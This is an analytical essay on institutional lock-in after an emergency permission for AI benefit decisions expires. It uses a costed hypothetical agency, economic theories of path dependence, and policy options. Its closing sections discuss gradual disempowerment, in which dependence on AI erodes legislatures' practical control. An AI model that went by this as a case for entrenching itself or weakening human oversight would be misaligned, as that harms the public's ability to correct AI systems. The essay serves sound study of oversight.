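Three quantities are enough to tell the cases apart:

- *d*, the yearly advantage of the human process, which is the yearly cost of the AI process minus the yearly cost of the human one, counting errors as well as wages and fees;
- *T*, the number of years ahead that the agency plans for;
- *S*, the one-off cost of returning the decisions to people.

If *d* is negative, the AI process is cheaper even when leaving it costs nothing, and the agency keeps the AI because it is the better option. If *d* is positive but *T* × *d* is below *S*, people would do the job better, but the gain over the planning period would not cover the cost of the change, so the agency is locked in. If *T* × *d* is above *S*, the gain from returning the decisions to people would more than cover that cost, and an agency that keeps the AI anyway is making a mistake.

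The benefits agency decides 288,000 claims a year, and a caseworker costs it $80,000 a year. These costs, like the agency, are invented:

| Yearly cost, $ million | AI process | Human process |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4.8 (60 caseworkers) | 19.2 (240 caseworkers) |
| Contract | 5.0 | 0 |
| Errors and appeals | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 21.8 | 20.2 |

The contract line covers the supplier's fee for each claim, hosting, security and the engineers who maintain the system. The human process costs $1.6 million a year less, so *d* is 1.6. To switch to it, the agency would have to spend $7.2 million on hiring and training 180 people, $2.8 million on restoring its data and $2 million on ending the contract early. *S* is therefore $12 million, which the agency would recover in 7.5 years.

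Managers who plan five years ahead would expect to save $8 million by spending $12 million to return the decisions to people, so they keep the AI. They are locked in because they would not choose the AI if they were starting afresh. Managers who plan eight years ahead would expect to save $12.8 million and should return the decisions. If the AI's errors cost $8 million a year instead of $12 million, the AI process would be $2.4 million a year cheaper than people, and the agency would have reason to keep it even if switching back were free.

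The calculations make returning decisions to people look easier than it is, for two reasons. First, they treat money in ten years' time as worth as much as money today. With a discount rate of 5% a year, the agency needs 9.6 years to recover its $12 million. Second, they leave out the claimants who wait. If the agency switched off the AI at expiry and only then began hiring, the backlog from the staffing calculation would add up to about 1.2 million months of waiting across all claims in the first year. Pricing each month at only $10 would double *S*. An agency that hires before expiry can avoid this cost.

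### How firm the answer is

Small changes in the assumptions change the verdict for a five-year planner:

| Change | AI process | Human process | *d* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8 | 20.2 | 1.6 | Locked in |
| The AI's errors cost 8 | 17.8 | 20.2 | −2.4 | Kept on its merits |
| The AI's errors cost 14 | 23.8 | 20.2 | 3.6 | Return pays |
| Caseworkers get 3% of claims wrong | 21.8 | 22.8 | −1.0 | Kept on its merits |
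| Caseworkers decide 75 claims a month | 21.8 | 26.6 | −4.8 | Kept on its merits |

The cost of the AI's errors matters most and is the hardest to know. If nothing else changes, the agency is locked in only when that cost is between $10.4 million and $12.8 million a year. Suppose a blind review of 300 claims finds 30 wrong. The true error rate is then plausibly between 6.6% and 13.4%. If every error costs the same, the errors cost between $7.9 million and $16.1 million a year, a range consistent with all three verdicts. If a review of 3,500 claims found the same error rate, the range would narrow to between $10.8 million and $13.2 million, enough to show that the AI isn't cheaper. That review would take 35 caseworkers a month and cost about $230,000 in wages, which is small compared with a $12 million decision.

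The estimated cost of caseworkers' errors needs checking just as carefully. If errors on 10% of claims cost $12 million, a $1 million cost means that caseworkers get only about 0.8% of claims wrong. That is optimistic, since reviewers of the Los Angeles debt cases found that 4% of the judgments they checked should never have been granted. If caseworkers get 2% wrong, *d* falls to 0.2 and the agency would need 60 years to recover its costs.

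The last row of the table is misleading. It uses the pace of caseworkers who are out of practice, so the agency would need 320 of them and the AI looks $4.8 million cheaper. But part of that difference exists because using the AI made people slower. A fair comparison uses the speed people reach after some weeks of practice.

An agency may also get the sign of *d* wrong if it looks only at its own budget and leaves out claimants' losses. Suppose half the cost of errors falls on claimants, who lose money or spend months appealing. The agency's accounts would then show $15.8 million for the AI and $19.7 million for people, so the AI would seem to save $3.9 million a year.

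*d* will also change over time, probably in the AI's favour. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) models when an organisation would replace an employee with AI. It adds the expected cost of failures, broken rules and lost reputation to the price of both the employee and the AI. It also spreads the cost of training an AI over everyone who uses it, so the price per task falls as more organisations adopt it, even if the AI doesn't improve. If the AI does improve, and the cost of its errors falls by 10% a year, the benefits agency's *d* would be 1.6 in the first year, 0.4 in the second and negative in the third, so the agency would never recover its $12 million. A contract that ties the agency to an old version of the AI would slow the fall in *d*.

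Banerjee and Singh deliberately leave out legal and political responses. A legislature may want people to decide claims even if that costs more, and it can calculate the difference. Where the AI is $2.4 million a year cheaper, using people costs about $8 more per claim. Some legislators will think that a fair price for having a person decide whether someone gets money to live on.

### The economics of lock-in

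The economist Brian Arthur gave the best-known account of how people can end up with a worse technology although everyone chooses sensibly. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, considered technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In one of his examples, which Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reprint, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Each gets a payoff that depends on how many chose the same one before:

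| Previous adopters | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Technology B | 4 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first person would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so they take A. A then pays slightly more and B pays the same, so the second person takes A too. Everyone after them does the same, although B would pay more once it had over 30 adopters. If a hundred people adopt in turn, A gives them 1,495 in total, while B would have given them 1,885.

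Chance can also determine which technology wins. In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), people from two groups with opposite tastes arrive in random order to choose between two technologies. Once one technology is far enough ahead, it becomes the better choice even for people who would otherwise prefer the other. Arthur concluded that the market may settle on the inferior option, that small taxes or subsidies may not shift it, and that nobody can predict the winner from supply and demand.

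A benefits agency is a single user making the same choice every year, so Arthur's model of adopters choosing one after another fits it only loosely. The conditions that the economic historian Paul David proposed fit better. Puffert's *Path Dependence*, a survey of the debate, lists them as parts that have to fit together, gains from using a common technique, and investments in equipment or skills that are hard to reverse. Puffert's main example is railway track. The most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from coal tramways near Newcastle. None of the original track or rolling stock is still in use, but the gauge lasted because new track had to fit the existing wheels and new wheels had to fit the existing track.

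An agency can replace every part of its emergency system with one that fits the other parts, and never return a decision to people. When the AI contract ends, it buys another AI that can read its records. When the records system wears out, it orders one that works with the AI. It hires new caseworkers to check AI decisions because that is the job available. Each choice is sensible by itself, so ordinary turnover won't bring the human process back, and somebody has to plan the change as a whole.

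### The objection that harmful lock-in is rare

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that the past limits later choices, but doubt that it often leaves people with a mistake they could fix. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separates three situations that others had treated as the same. An early choice may persist and do no harm. It may turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. Or it may persist although a better option is known and the gain from switching exceeds the cost. Only the last, which they call third-degree path dependence, is a market failure.

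By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, the five-year planner is not making an error, because the losses from leaving would exceed the gains. The same is true of a company that keeps an old machine until it wears out. Liebowitz and Margolis also mention the legal scholar Mark Roe, whose "semi-strong" category covers exactly what the test calls lock-in, a path that is not the best but is not worth fixing. The eight-year planner who keeps the AI, by contrast, would be making the remediable error that they consider rare.

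They think it is rare because somebody can usually profit from preventing it. In Arthur's example, suppose a company owns technology B. It can pay the first 20 adopters the difference between B and A, which comes to about 63 in total. After that, B is at least as attractive as A without a subsidy. The adopters as a group end up 390 better off, and the company can collect some of that gain through higher prices. Buyers who look ahead may also choose B without any payment. So Arthur's result requires that buyers see only their own immediate payoff and that nobody can profit from knowing more.

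Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the standard examples of lock-in, that typists are stuck with the slower QWERTY keyboard and that VHS, an inferior video format, won by luck. They traced most of the evidence that August Dvorak's keyboard layout is much faster to Dvorak himself, including a US Navy study that he supervised. VHS beat Beta, which had a two-year start, because VHS tapes could record for longer.

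Puffert replies that most claims about path dependence never depended on a fixable mistake. People usually have poor foresight about new technologies, so they can commit themselves before anyone knows which option is better. An agency that brings in AI within weeks during an emergency is in this position, because it can't know how damaging the errors will be until after it has moved its caseworkers to other jobs.

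Another reason the objection is weaker for a public agency is that nobody owns the human process. The AI's supplier profits if the agency keeps the AI, so it may well offer a discount when the permission is about to expire. But if returning to the human process would save the public $1.6 million a year, no company can finance the $12 million and collect the savings. Liebowitz and Margolis concede much of this. They write that politics has no complete equivalent of the entrepreneur who gets rich by selling a better solution, and that they are less confident of escaping bad paths where law develops from earlier law.

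A finance ministry can pay the $12 million, as the entrepreneur would in a market. The human process would save $32 million over 20 years, so the ministry would come out well ahead if *d* held steady. The agency is locked in because of its five-year budget, and a grant or a long loan would release it.

*S* can also fall on its own. In two years the contract will end and the $2 million exit cost will disappear. If 80 former caseworkers came back after a month's refresher training and the agency hired only 100 new people, *S* would drop to about $7.3 million, less than the $8 million a five-year planner expects to gain. A locked-in agency should therefore redo this calculation shortly before the contract ends and stay in touch with its former caseworkers.

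### Returning the decision

Once the permission expires, a government can return decisions to people, authorise the AI through ordinary law, or extend the emergency power. The case for returning decisions to people is strongest when *T* × *d* exceeds *S*, or when legislators accepted AI decisions only because of the crisis. Doing so also shows other agencies that expiry dates are enforced. But it costs money immediately, while the savings are uncertain and come later, and a bad handover harms claimants.

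The government doesn't have to return every decision to people. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, argue that people can stay in control of fast AI systems if the AI has no authority over decisions that are very costly to reverse. For the benefits agency, refusals are the clearest candidates, because a family that loses its home over a wrongful one can't get it back through an appeal. If the AI would refuse a quarter of claims, the agency could give those 6,000 a month to its 60 remaining caseworkers, who can decide exactly that many at their old pace. Caseworkers would soon guess that the AI would have refused every claim they saw, so the agency should mix in some that the AI would approve, and would need a few more staff.

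The other 18,000 claims would still be AI decisions and would need a legal basis. By Shu and Wei's own reasoning, they also can't be assumed harmless, because rare failures add up when a system acts often enough. If one approval in 10,000 caused irreversible harm, say by paying a violent former partner, 18,000 approvals a month would produce at least one such case in about five months out of six.

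### Authorising the AI through ordinary law

When the AI is better on its merits, returning the work to people makes the service worse just to meet an expiry date that legislators set before they knew how the AI would perform. Passing an ordinary law instead lets them debate the system openly and add conditions that emergency laws tend to omit, such as an accuracy standard, a right to have a person reconsider the claim from scratch, and regular publication of errors. Norway's benefits agency automates decisions under ordinary law. A new law could also require people to keep deciding a random tenth of claims without the AI, which would take 24 caseworkers, preserve some skills and provide a running estimate of *d*.

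Legislators may ratify an arrangement they can no longer undo and call it a choice. The benefits agency's figures show how this could happen. At the start of the emergency the agency still had its staff, so *S* was close to zero, and a legislature planning for five years would have preferred people by $8 million. After 12 months *S* is $12 million, and the same legislature prefers the AI by $4 million. It has learned nothing new about the AI in that time, so its preference changed only because leaving became more expensive.

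The later vote is defensible, since the $12 million is a real cost whoever caused it, but it creates a bad incentive. If agencies expect legislators to approve whatever has become too expensive to remove, an agency that wants to keep its AI has a reason to let its manual procedures decay. The agency doesn't need a plan to do this, because neglecting the procedures costs less than maintaining them.

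An earlier review would help. If *S* grew by $1 million a month, it would pass $8 million after eight months, so a review at month six could still find that returning was worth the money. Legislators could also ask the agency to report *d* and *S* separately. A minister who says the AI should stay because it decides better is relying on *d*, and one who says nobody could cope without it is relying on *S*. In the second case, a permanent law would be wrong, and a short authorisation with money for recruitment would fit better.

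### Extending the emergency power

An extension is the quickest course, and sometimes the only way to keep payments going. By the staffing calculation, a year's extension with recruitment starting in the first week would also let the agency return every claim to people without making anyone wait. If the sample of checked decisions is too small to support a conclusion, a few more months would allow a larger sample.

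An agency that uses the extension the way it used the first year will find it harder to return decisions to people when the extension ends, because more of the original caseworkers will have left and each costs $40,000 to replace. The extension may also end without new evidence. France, for example, postponed the evaluation of its camera trial when it extended the trial.

The power was also meant for a crisis. Extending it afterward keeps the AI running under rules that legislators accepted in a hurry, without making them defend it as a normal part of government. For these reasons, an extension is the weakest of the three courses unless the new law forces the AI's role to shrink. The law could cap the AI at 18,000 claims a month for the first six months, while recruits train, then lower the cap by 3,000 each month until it reached zero in the twelfth. Anyone could check the agency's monthly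 figures against the cap, and an agency that had failed to hire would exceed it early.

### Does dependence empty legal control?

All three courses assume that the legislature can still choose. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that growing reliance on AI could slowly take that ability away, even if no AI system ever seeks power. They say two things keep governments and economies roughly in line with what people want. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have to keep people reasonably content. If AI does the work, governments have less need to keep people content, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people's deliberate control to weaken too. They compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which need little from their citizens and tend to listen to them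 less.

Lock-in could leave the forms of democracy in place. Politicians would still pass laws, but would ask AI systems what to pass, how to write it and what existing law means. Oversight boards would still meet, but might not be able to control the systems that carry out policy. An expiry date is a small example of deliberate control, because it lets the legislature end the permission. But if an agency can't pay anyone without its AI, letting the permission lapse would also stop the payments, so the legislature will hardly ever do it.

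Kulveit and colleagues also explain why returning decisions to people might become harder before an agency delegates any to AI. Few people will train for work they expect AI to take over, and few employers will pay to train them. The benefits agency could then get no applicants for its 180 jobs, whatever it offers.

A rescue by the state, such as paying *S*, may fail if the state itself depends on AI. The essay *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* argues that people who count on such rescues tend to look at one part of society at a time. They expect the state to correct the economy, or culture to correct the state, although all three are coming to rely less on people at the same time. In the example above, the finance ministry rescues the agency, but the ministry has the same problem if its own analysts depend on AI to work out *d* and *S*.

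The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes the most direct criticism of this picture. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, organise, strike and vote, and countries with different institutions will respond differently. He points to the screenwriters who have already bargained over the use of AI, and to the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, though he grants that such revolts often had little lasting effect. He expects some people to resist AI, and a bloc of companies and workers who live off it to defend it. That bloc would make an expired permission harder to enforce.

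In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the best recent case that institutions can adapt. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but hold that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. Institutions are therefore a source of stability, they argue, but need serious reform to go on doing their job. They criticise both people who believe that superintelligent AI will overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed. In their view, slowing change can gain time, but preserving the status quo for its own sake blocks real improvements.

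When an emergency permission expires, returning to the pre-emergency procedure is only one option, and maybe a poor one. A better-designed agency might let AI collect the documents and have people decide the claims, with enough staff to do it. However, Kapoor and colleagues were announcing a new research organisation, and they offer more of an agenda than evidence that agencies have managed such reforms. The inertia that makes organisations slow to adopt AI will also make them slow to stop using it. An emergency removes only the first delay, when officials skip tests and competitive tenders.

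The cases in earlier sections support each side in part. The Pentagon's removal of Claude shows that a government can still enforce a decision against a system its staff want to keep. But the Pentagon only changed suppliers, and no comparable case shows a large organisation returning decisions to people when keeping AI would have been more convenient. Legal control over a particular supplier therefore looks robust, but control over whether AI decides at all has hardly been tried.

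When a single agency depends on AI, the legislature keeps legal control and can still have people decide the claims if it is willing to pay *S*. In effect, Kulveit and colleagues predict that *S* will rise everywhere, faster than governments' ability or willingness to pay it, while Kapoor and colleagues predict that institutions can reform quickly enough to prevent this. Agencies could help test these predictions by publishing an estimate of *S* every year. If *S* kept rising even where the law required agencies to keep staff, procedures and data ready for a return to human decisions, the case for Kulveit and colleagues' prediction would be much stronger.
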